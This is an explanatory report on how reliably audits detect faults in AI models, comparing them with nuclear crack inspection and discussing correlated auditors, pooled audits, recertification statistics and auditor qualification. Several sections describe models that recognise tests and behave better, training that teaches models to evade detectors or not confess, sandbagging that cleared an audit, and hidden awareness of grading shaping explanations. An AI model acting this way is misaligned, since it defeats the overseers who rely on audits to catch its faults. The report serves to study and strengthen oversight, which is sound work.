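A language model used as an auditor may come from the same family as the model it audits. Suppose both learned from the same training data that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe. If the audited model recommends that dose, the auditor would not flag it, and neither would ten copies of the auditor. An audit firm that uses such a model can have this problem even if it is financially independent of the developer.

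Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula that reliability engineers use for backup systems that fail together. They assume that something the auditors share makes all of them miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each auditor misses it independently with probability q. The chance that the fault escapes k auditors is then

P(escape) = γ + (1 − γ)q<sup>k</sup>

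With γ = 0.2 and q = 0.3, each auditor misses 44% of faults (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). The table compares these auditors with others who also miss 44% each but whose misses are unrelated.

| Number of auditors | Faults missed, with a shared cause | Faults missed, with unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 27.2% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 0.03% |

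Auditors who share a cause of missed faults will together miss at least 20% of faults, however many of them inspect the model. If one of them is instead paired with an auditor whose misses are unrelated, the two together miss 19.4% of faults, even though the second auditor is no better alone.

The values 0.2 and 0.3 are only illustrative. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume the values in their calculations rather than measuring them, and they warn against quoting the results as detection rates for any real system.

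The closest measurement they cite is Guneet Kohli's finding that nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes. The usual formula for the number of independent votes is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. For nine judges to amount to two votes, ρ must be about 0.44. If ρ were 0.5, adding more judges would never bring the total above two. Those judges were rating generated text, though, and the errors of auditors looking for faults may be more or less correlated.

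Even a correct figure for the correlation would not prove that there is a limit. If each judge misses 10% of faults, the shared-cause formula gives a limit of about 4.6%, and nine judges almost reach it. But the same correlation fits a model in which faults simply vary in difficulty, where nine judges miss only 0.94% and adding more keeps helping. Taiko Toeda raised this point after repeating Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, and they now accept it and treat the limit as an upper bound. Distinguishing the two explanations would require panels of at least three auditors examining models with known faults.

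Unrelated auditors can still miss the same faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that people had written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Theorists later attributed such results to inputs that are hard for everyone. A human auditor shares no weights with an AI auditor, but both may find the same faults hard to detect. They may also read the same incomplete records. If a logging system cuts off long conversations, no auditor who relies on those logs can find a fault that appears only after the cutoff.

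### What auditors gained by pooling their findings

The trial of sabotaged research directly measured how much additional audits help, because several people audited each record separately. Shenoy and colleagues gave each auditor one point for fully identifying a planted flaw and half a point for partly identifying it, then pooled audits by taking the best result for each flaw. The average score rose from 21.9% for one human audit to 33.9% for two and 47.0% for all three to six audits of each record.

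If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the auditors independent, two audits would have scored about 39% and the full set about 68%. The actual scores were lower, which suggests that some flaws were hard for every auditor. Every auditor of a record also received the same two AI-written audits, which may have contributed to the shortfall.

In practice the gain from pooling would be smaller, because achieving the pooled scores requires someone who can tell which diagnoses are right. On the sabotaged records, auditors made about three wrong suggestions for every right one. Their confidence was little help in telling them apart, as the median was 30% for right suggestions and 20% for wrong ones. Pooling also adds false calls. If a record counted as suspicious when either of two auditors flagged it, the trial's false-call rate at the 54% threshold could rise from 31% to about 52%.

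Several short audits by different people may still be better than a single long one. For the serious flaws, three 30-minute audits together scored 39.0%, compared with 25.2% for one 90-minute audit. Shenoy and colleagues made this comparison afterwards from the auditors' interim reports, so it doesn't show how people would work if they had only half an hour.

Combining different auditors had mixed results:

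| Two pooled reports | Score on serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Two people | 37.9% |
| One person and Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% |
| Two from Fable 5.1 | 55.9% |
| One from Fable 5.1 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.6% |

Adding a report from a different model was barely better than adding a second report from Fable 5.1, which had used a different auditing procedure for each report. This is some evidence that changing vendors isn't enough to make two audits independent. It doesn't measure the danger of using a related model as the auditor, because a person had planted these flaws. Even with every human and AI report pooled, 13 of the 33 flaws had not been fully identified.

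### Models that recognise the test

If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, even very different auditors can all miss the same fault. This effect of evaluation awareness has no equivalent in metal inspection.

Developers and outside assessors have found that many recent models can recognize when they are being tested. In October 2025, Nolan reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. In February 2026, Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for developers, examined Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But the model was so aware of being tested that Apollo could not meaningfully assess its alignment, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The absence of egregious misalignment in these tests was therefore weak evidence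 that the model was safe.

The simplest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic also looks for signs of it in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these results for individual turns in its behavioural audit:

| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
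| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model's text revealed awareness of being tested in only about one in seven of the turns where its activations clearly showed it. Reading activations also missed some cases. It gave no clear sign in most of the few turns where the model mentioned a test, so the true rate may be higher. In the main tests, the activations showed awareness in about 29% of whole transcripts. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, for it to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour in unusual situations.

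A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. To check, researchers can suppress the activations that represent awareness of being tested and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, considers this approach among the system card's most innovative. Suppressing activations can also disturb a model in other ways, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of suppressing unrelated activations.

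Later reports also describe evaluation awareness. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded or rewarded. Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in writing more often than GPT-5.5, and the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than before.

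The companies use different tests and definitions, so these reports can't be combined into a trend, but they show that auditors can't assume a leading model is unaware that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on awareness. In trials, models trying to hide problems have misled current audits.

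### How much recognition could distort a result

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) calculates how large the error could be. It considers a rule that certifies a system only if a test shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the system fails less than 5% of the time. With 400 test answers, the system passes if it fails 11 times or fewer. The calculation assumes that the system fails 60% less often whenever it recognises a test, so a system that fails 6% of the time in real use would fail only 2.4% of the time in a test it always recognised.

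| Share of test prompts recognised | Chance of certifying a system that fails 6% of the time | Chance of certifying one that fails 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.015 | below 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.087 | 0.005 |
| 75% | 0.330 | 0.061 |
| All | 0.743 | 0.371 |

A system that fails 6% of the time in real use but always recognises the audit has a 0.743 chance of wrongly passing, compared with 0.002 if it can't tell the audit from real use. A second test of the same kind would add little protection, because the system would pass both about 55% of the time. A larger test of 4,000 answers would be worse. The system would pass almost every time, because the test would measure its 2.4% failure rate under audit more precisely.

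This calculation is hypothetical, and its result depends on the assumed 60% drop in failures. But it shows why realistic tests are worth the effort even if some models still recognise them. If the first system recognises half of the test prompts instead of all of them, the chance of wrongly certifying it falls from 74% to 9%.

### Sampling from real use

Developers can make a test realistic by building it from real work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misaligned behaviour with a simulation based on the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. A simulation may still differ from real use in ways a model can detect. If the model's output doesn't mention the difference, the developer may wrongly conclude that the test was convincing.

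deVadoss proposes auditing real use directly. Before the system receives its first request, an auditor chooses at random which requests to check, for example 400 of the next 100,000. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment, a code that fixes the choice without revealing it. The system then works normally. Afterwards, independent reviewers judge the selected answers, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can confirm it hasn't changed. The system can't behave differently on the selected requests because it has no information about which they are.

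This works only if reviewers can judge the answers afterward and the system can't observe them doing so. It also finds failures only after they reach real users, so a developer can't rely on it alone to catch faults that could do serious harm.

Random sampling can still miss a fault confined to a small part of ordinary use. In deVadoss's example, the system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of use, and 2% of the time elsewhere. An audit of 400 answers would certify the system about 85% of the time. Showing that the system performs acceptably for that group would take about 31,200 answers.

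### How training can spoil a detector

When inspectors reject a cracked disk, their decision doesn't change how cracks in other disks reflect sound. A developer who finds a fault in a model, however, may use the same detector to train the fault away. Training then adjusts the weights until the detector stops flagging the fault. This can remove the fault or change only what the detector responds to, and the detector gives the same clean result either way.

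Suppose 20 versions of a model have a fault and a probe flags 18 of them. The developer retrains those 18 until the probe no longer flags any. If the training removes the fault from 12 but changes only the signal the probe detects in the other six, eight faulty versions remain, including the two that the probe missed at first. All 20 versions now pass, and the probe's detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero.

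Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by training the *AuditBench* models not to confess. The faults remained, but questioning the models became a less effective way to find them.

It is less certain whether ordinary safety training has this effect on current models. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models may have learned to evade detection. It says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, and that ruling it out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

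Models also sometimes recognise during training that they are being graded. Digital Applied (2026), analysing Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, says that the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in certain coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code itself. This limited effect could still mislead an auditor who judges a model mainly by its explanations.

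Developers can protect a detector by keeping it out of training, but they also have to avoid using it to choose between versions. If a detector catches a fault 90% of the time and a developer tries ten faulty versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes, assuming the misses are independent. Releasing whichever version passes would select for a fault the detector misses.

The detector kept in reserve should also work differently from those used in training. Two probes built from the same examples of deception may respond to the same activations, so training against one could make both less reliable. Fine-tuning a copy of the model to test for withheld ability relies on different evidence. If the reserve detector finds a fault and the developer retrains the model until it passes that detector, auditors will need another one to check the repair.

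## When a model should be inspected again

Engineers can calculate how fast a missed crack would grow, so airlines can schedule the next inspection in advance, usually after half the time the crack would need to become dangerous. A fault in a model doesn't grow while the weights stay the same, but a few months after an auditor misses it, the model may have answered millions more requests, from different people and with different tools. This increases the model's exposure by an amount that no known law predicts.

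### What takes the place of crack growth

Developers often train a model further after release, which can add a fault or change an existing one. New tools can make an old fault more harmful. A model that sometimes invents account numbers may only confuse people in a chat, but it could send money to a stranger once a bank connects it to a payment system. Memory lets a mistake in one conversation affect later ones. deVadoss therefore treats the model, its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits as one configuration, and a claim about the configuration's failure rate no longer holds if any of them changes.

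Longer tasks give a rare fault more chances to appear. If a model makes a serious mistake in one step out of 100,000, a ten-step task goes wrong about once in 10,000 attempts, and a 1,000-step task about once in 100. Running many copies has a similar effect, because a thousand copies working for an hour do as much work as one copy does in six weeks. The copies also share the same weights and therefore the same faults, whereas each turbine disk has its own cracks.

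New users can suddenly make a rare fault common. Suppose a model gives bad advice only in one language, which accounts for one request in a million. If the developer launches the service where people speak that language, and the language's share of requests rises to one in 100, the fault will appear 10,000 times as often.

People also find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, with new prompts or with software that helps it plan and use tools. For this reason, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the result of a one-time ability test as a lower bound. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing risk. An audit that finds a model too weak to be dangerous can therefore become outdated even if the developer does nothing.

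Such changes can happen within one quarter. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite cyberattacks that used Anthropic's model. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the attacks. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI.

### New faults and old ones

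Some faults are introduced by a particular change to a model, such as a round of training, so an earlier audit can't have found them. The best time to look for these faults is right after the change, when auditors can compare the new version with the previous one.

Other faults are present from the start but appear only when someone uses the model in a certain way. A scheduling assistant that mishandles 29 February might work normally until 2028. Auditing it after every update would not help unless an auditor tried that date. To catch such a fault early, somebody has to monitor the model in use or audit it again when its use changes.

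When a failure appears, developers can often tell whether the fault is old or new by running the same request on earlier versions, if they have kept them. If an earlier version also fails, the fault is old and the audits of that version missed it. If only the latest version fails, the last change probably introduced the fault, and developers should ask why nobody found it when the change was made.

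### How long a clean audit lasts

The highest failure rate a model audit could have missed corresponds to the largest crack an inspection could have missed. If auditors see no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen answers, they can use the sampling formula to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. At a rate just under that limit, a service with a million uses a day would have almost 1,000 failures a day.

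Suppose the developer will tolerate at most ten failures before the next check. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the model reaches ten failures after 10,000 uses, so the clean result covers about 14 minutes of service. To cover 90 days, the audit would have to rule out any rate above about one in nine million, which would take about 27 million answers without a failure.

Now suppose the model has a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses. It occurs about ten times a day, or 900 times in a quarter. A quarterly audit of 3,000 answers has a 97% chance of seeing none of these failures. More frequent audits help slowly:

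| What the developer checks | Answers checked in 90 days | Chance that they include a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers once a quarter | 3,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 answers once a month | 9,000 | 9% |
| 3,000 answers once a week | 39,000 | 32% |
| 3,000 answers every day | 270,000 | 93% |
| 1% of all uses | 900,000 | over 99.9% |

Even with daily audits, there is only a 50% chance of seeing a failure within the first 23 days, and about 230 failures will have occurred by then. If neither the model nor its use has changed, repeating the audit is the same as taking a larger sample, and earlier clean results still count as evidence.

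A monitor that checks every use would check all ten failures each day. Even if it detected only one in ten, it would have a better than 99.9% chance of detecting at least one within a week. This assumes each failure has the same chance of being detected. If the monitor can't detect this kind of failure, it will miss all 900. It also needs a low false-call rate, since wrongly flagging even 0.1% of harmless uses would mean 1,000 false calls a day.

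### Inspecting by the calendar

Audits on a fixed schedule take place even if nobody has noticed a problem or reported a change. They can therefore catch gradual changes, such as staff slowly abandoning a review procedure, and changes that nobody thought important enough to mention. They miss problems that appear and do harm between audits.

Gomez and colleagues report that internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two to three years. They also report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer following that pace could release three models between annual audits. They recommend annual audits mainly for matters that change slowly, such as board oversight of safety, and more frequent audits for the models themselves.

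Frequent audits take a lot of time. A formal internal audit often lasts several weeks and requires interviews and documents from the teams that work on safety. In an illustrative annual plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for an audit of tests for dangerous cyber abilities. Repeating that audit every quarter would take 400 days a year. They note that even high-risk industries rarely document audits this frequent, and suggest reserving them for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident.

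A deadline can also lower the quality of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). It said the extra days had let its teams improve how they drew out the model's abilities, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. A hurried negative result on a dangerous-capability test may be worse than a late one, because the company may rely on it for months.

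### Inspecting after a change or an incident

An event rule directs inspection to the moments when new faults are most likely to enter, such as a training run, a release, a new tool or an incident. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) described tests of Astra, a model then unreleased. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities. A company waiting for its next six-monthly review might have found this out much later.

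Formal reviews take longer than such tests. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that give only limited assurance and take six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the 110 days between major releases. The next model could therefore be well advanced by the time a review of the current one is finished.

Event rules miss changes in use that the developer hasn't noticed, and old faults that no change reveals. They also depend on someone deciding which changes matter. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that its status drop automatically when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification.

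If the threshold for repeating an audit is too low, auditors spend their time on trivial updates, but if it is too high, small changes can add up without triggering one. Suppose a developer repeats the audit only when an update raises the failure rate by at least 50%. Ten updates that each raise it by 20% would never trigger an audit, but together they would make failures about six times as common. Google avoids this problem for capabilities by comparing each new version with the last one that received a full assessment, rather than with the version just before it.

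### Continuous monitoring

Automated monitoring can catch old faults when use triggers them and detect changes that nobody reported. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for whatever changes fastest, including a model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it. They would combine it with event-driven reviews and, every six or twelve months, deeper audits of slow-changing matters such as safety culture.

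Monitoring needs fewer interviews and document requests than repeated audits, but developers have to build and maintain the system, protect the sensitive data it collects and check that it works. Gomez and colleagues mention the risk of an "infinite regress", in which each automated auditor needs another to oversee it. Engineers can avoid this by testing the monitor on planted failures. If they know what share it catches and how often it flags harmless behaviour, they can judge how far to trust it when it flags nothing.

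Even a monitor that detects every failure can be slow to detect a moderate rise in the failure rate. deVadoss simulated a system that received 2,000 requests. It failed 2% of the time in the first half and more often in the second. Once the monitor had enough evidence of a change, it raised an alarm, and a more reliable fallback, such as human staff, took over the work.

| Failure rate after the change | Runs with an alarm | Average delay | Failures without monitoring | Failures with monitoring |
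|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 55 requests | 220 | 41 |
| 8% | 45% | 490 requests | 100 | 84 |

The monitor in this simulation judged every answer correctly and immediately. A real one would make mistakes and might have to wait days to learn whether an answer was wrong, so its delays would probably be longer.

An alarm is useful only if the developer can act on it, and switching a system off also has a cost. Suppose each failure costs $100 and the fallback fails 1% of the time. Replacing a system that fails 8% of the time avoids an average of $7 in failures per task, so the fallback is worth using only if it adds less than that to the cost of each task. For a system that fails 20% of the time, the limit is $19. deVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only the AI system's failures will favour withdrawal whatever the fallback costs.

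Monitoring, like sampling from real use, finds a fault only after it has appeared, which is too late if the first failure could cause a disaster. Monitoring individual answers also won't reveal a fault that looks like ordinary weakness, such as sandbagging. A search before release is still necessary for both kinds of fault, even though it may miss them.

### What the companies have committed to

The leading developers combine these rules in different ways. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models, and internal models that could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automating research, than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable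 model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds.

Anthropic schedules reports rather than particular tests, so a new report doesn't necessarily mean that auditors have examined an older model again. But each report must describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards and review decisions to use risky models internally since the last report. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by AI systems. This would be a form of continuous monitoring, but the policy lists it among the measures for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research.

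OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It will also reassess a model covered by the EU's AI Act, and update the report as appropriate, if it has reason to believe the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Such reasons include further training that materially changes the model's abilities, riskier uses or connections to other systems, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

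OpenAI wrote these terms to meet the EU code, so they show how one major developer interprets its duties. As OpenAI reads it, the code requires a decision about the report every six months and a new assessment when something important changes, but not a full audit at fixed intervals. The exception for an upcoming release could leave a gap, because people may keep using the old model after the new one is released.

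Google fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. It checks for this by comparing versions after further training, using general benchmarks and sometimes shorter forms of its danger tests. Google's framework sets no fixed interval for retesting models, although Google reviews the framework at least once a year.

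A trigger based on capability could miss a new fault that leaves a model's abilities unchanged. If further training made a model less honest without improving its benchmark scores, Google's rule for repeating capability assessments would not require a new one. Google has a separate rule for models that are so capable of stealth and so aware of their situation that it can't rule out their undermining human control. It will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk of these models, but doesn't say how often.

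Some earlier commitments referred to the amount of computation used in training. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute also counts gains in efficiency, so using three times the computation three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. Anthropic's policy before October 2024 mentioned a sixfold safety margin, but the company later said it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques.

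Effective compute is the closest equivalent in these policies so far to an aircraft's flight count. It increases steadily, and a developer can calculate it in advance. However, it measures what goes into making a model rather than how people use it, so it does not change when a developer adds a tool or gains ten million users.

### What repeated certification does to error rates

If every material change ends a certificate, a model that changes often needs many new ones, and each test is another chance to certify an unacceptable system by mistake. deVadoss compared three ways of controlling this risk in simulated systems. Each system went through 24 rounds of certification, with 400 answers tested in each round. A failure rate of 5% or more counted as unacceptable. In each round, the system had a 70% chance of having a 2% failure rate and a 30% chance of having a 5% failure rate.

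The simplest schedule allows a 5% risk of error in every round. A stricter one starts at 2.5% and halves the allowed risk each round, so the total never exceeds 5%. The third, called alpha-investing, gives the developer a budget of allowed error. Each test puts some of the budget at risk, and each certificate restores some of it.

| Schedule | Acceptable systems certified | Chance of at least one false certificate in 24 rounds | Approximate share of certificates that were false |
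|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Halve the risk each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Under the simplest schedule, a system at the limit passes any one test about 3.6% of the time. A developer who submitted such a system 24 times would have a 58% chance of passing at least once. The risk of false certificates comes mainly from borderline systems. When deVadoss set the failure rate of the unacceptable systems at 8%, false certificates almost disappeared under every schedule.

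Alpha-investing did slightly worse than the simplest schedule on all three measures, but it protects against false certificates when most systems are unacceptable. If all 24 systems were at the limit, the simplest schedule would produce about 0.85 false certificates on average, while alpha-investing guarantees an average of no more than 0.05. Its advantage therefore depends on how many unacceptable systems developers submit, which a regulator may not know.

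Halving the allowed risk each round gives the strongest protection against any false certificate, but it soon rejects nearly every system. In the first round, a system can fail up to 11 of the 400 answers and still pass. By the fifteenth, it can fail at most two, and an acceptable system has only about a 1% chance of passing. Testing 1,600 answers instead would raise that chance to about 96%. A developer who recertified a model only at major releases, every 110 days, would reach the fifteenth round in about four and a half years, while one who changed and recertified it every week would get there in less than four months.

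## Who would qualify auditors, and what a detection standard could require

A model's certificate is only as reliable as the auditor who inspected the model. For the same reason, industries where a missed crack could kill people test their inspectors as well as their parts.

### How industry qualifies crack inspections

Certification covers an inspector's general competence. In the US nuclear industry, employers certified their own inspectors after training and examinations, following a recommended practice called SNT-TC-1A. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), inspectors' minimum competence varied significantly because the practice was a set of guidelines that left the standard to each employer.

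A performance demonstration is a practical test for a particular job. The American Welding Society (AWS) describes it as a supplement to certification that shows a technician can follow a given procedure and get acceptable results.

The nuclear industry turned to blind demonstrations after detailed rules failed. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the code for inspecting US nuclear plants. Early editions prescribed how to calibrate the equipment, angle the sound beam and scan the metal, but inspectors still missed cracks, some of them large enough to leak. In the early 1980s, researchers gave inspection teams training and an improved procedure, but the teams did little better in blind tests. In 1989, ASME published Appendix VIII to Section XI of the code, which lets inspectors choose their own calibration method if the whole inspection passes a test.

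Appendix VIII covers the procedure, the equipment and the inspector. The procedure has to find every flaw in a test that contains at least 30. The written procedure must name the instrument's maker and model, and the test administrator records the software version. Each inspector then uses a qualified procedure in a smaller blind test, and must score a minimum number of hits without exceeding a maximum number of false calls.

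A small test can't measure an inspector's detection rate precisely. The table applies the NRC's formula to four possible pass marks.

| Share of cracks the inspector finds | Passes 4 of 5 | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes 8 of 10 | Passes 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 74% | 33% | 68% | 38% |
| 95% | 98% | 77% | 99% | 91% |

Requiring inspectors to find 5 out of 5 cracks fails most poor inspectors, but also almost a quarter of very good ones. A test with ten cracks separates the two groups better. Even so, if an inspector finds 8 out of 10, we can say with 95% confidence only that their detection rate is at least about 49%. The NRC describes the test as a screen for trained people whose procedure has already passed a harder test. If untrained people could take it too, the organisers would have to make it harder.

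Allowing retakes makes a test worse at screening out poor inspectors. An inspector who finds half of all cracks has about a 5% chance of passing an 8-of-10 test once, but about a 25% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Many inspectors need several attempts. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), a review by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose centre administers the US nuclear tests, reports that experienced and certified inspectors rarely had a pass rate above 50% on their first attempt at a realistic test. Some who failed were probably good inspectors who had bad luck, but the low pass rate suggests that certification alone was weak evidence of skill.

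Detection of cracks in stainless steel piping improved between a blind trial in 1981 and the demonstrations up to 2001, even counting the candidates who failed. But qualified inspections can still miss cracks. At the North Anna nuclear plant, inspectors missed five in one weld, which were discovered only when workers prepared the weld for reinforcement. The NRC mentions problems with the probe's design, the use of manual inspection, the technical case for the method and the practice specimen made for the site.

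### The European method and its rules for machine learning

Nuclear operators in many European countries follow a method from ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification. ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines trials with a technical justification, which is a written case based on laboratory results, mathematical models, physical reasoning and past inspections. Some trials are blind, while in open trials the inspectors know about the flaws.

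ENIQ relies on the written case because a statistical trial often needs more flaws than anyone can supply. Engineers can test an ultrasonic method on a few cracks at the worst angles, then use physics to argue that it would also find easier ones. The result applies only within stated limits, such as a range of wall thickness. An independent panel judges the evidence. It may be an outside organisation, an independent unit within the operator, or a group that meets for one qualification.

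Operators don't have to qualify every routine inspection. ENIQ (2025) lets them match the depth of qualification to the case, from a short statement based on existing evidence to full-scale blind trials. The reason for a trial is stronger when a missed flaw would matter more, or when the method is more difficult or unusual.

One drawback of this flexibility is that the method gives no explicit guidance on how to weigh the written case against the trial results, as *Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the European Methodology* points out. Annis and Gandossi describe the assurance it provides as usually qualitative, so even the nuclear industry doesn't always measure a detection rate before relying on an inspection.

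The closest precedent for qualifying an AI auditor is ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), which covers software that learns to recognise flaws from examples. The developer must freeze the software and record its version before the test. The final test data must be independent of the training data, and the developer must show that the software works on flaws it has not seen. A copy may keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors can't use its results until that copy has qualified too.

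ENIQ concludes that the software needs qualification even if a person makes the final decision, because its output can influence that person. The same reasoning applies to model audits. In the sabotaged-research trial, for example, human auditors read AI-written audits before giving their own verdicts.

### Who audits models now

AI developers' own teams examine their models before release. Anthropic's team does this with the method Bowman used in the saboteur trial. Some outsiders have had similar access since October 2026, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff could work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

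In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire; the last two study models' behaviour and inner workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

A detection rate applies only to the tools, level of access and amount of time used to measure it. If those details are redacted, readers can't tell whether the rate applies to a new audit. Delaying publication matters less for a rate measured on models with planted faults than for a fault in a model that people are already using.

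Public authorities can also examine models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore insist on an examination that a company might refuse a private auditor.

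We can't judge how often auditors would find a fault from their access or legal power. The team in the sandbagging trial had full access to the weights and still cleared a sandbagging model. METR's staff at Anthropic may do much better, but we can't tell from the terms of their access.

### What the main proposals would measure

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust an audit. AAL-1, which they describe as the best practice at the start of 2026, is a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not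 yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would continuously verify the company's claims and could rule out significant deception by the company.

They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

In the proposal's summary, the levels depend on access, breadth and how much the auditor takes on trust, rather than on a measured detection rate. They address the risk that a company misleads its auditors. But an honest company can have a faulty model without knowing it, and an auditor who sees everything the company sees may miss the fault too. An AAL certificate would be more informative if it also included a detection rate for each kind of fault the auditors looked for.

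Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors work inside the company and have direct access to its board. A chief audit executive would lead the work and could bring in outside specialists. The auditors would examine the models, the company's decision-making, and the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest.

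Gomez and colleagues compare audits by cost, disruption and how quickly their findings go out of date, but not by detection rate. The auditors they describe would check whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect a model's real behaviour, which would give them a reason to ask how often the tests miss a known fault. They would also be well placed to check that the safety team had used a qualified version of an auditing tool within its stated limits.

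In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards can do harm because they multiply, contradict each other and quickly go out of date. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a connection to an image generator. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT began using language models to carry out multi-step plans, a use that no audit of the underlying model had anticipated. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would update auditing methods, as similar boards do in accounting. The board would also examine how a company develops its models, as well as the finished product.

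This argument is about who should write the rules, and it doesn't settle whether they should require a detection rate. But a required rate would need such a board, because somebody has to decide which faults to test for, retire old specimens and change the tests when models change. Manheim and colleagues also warn, from experience in the pharmaceutical industry, that companies can gain control of the bodies that regulate them.

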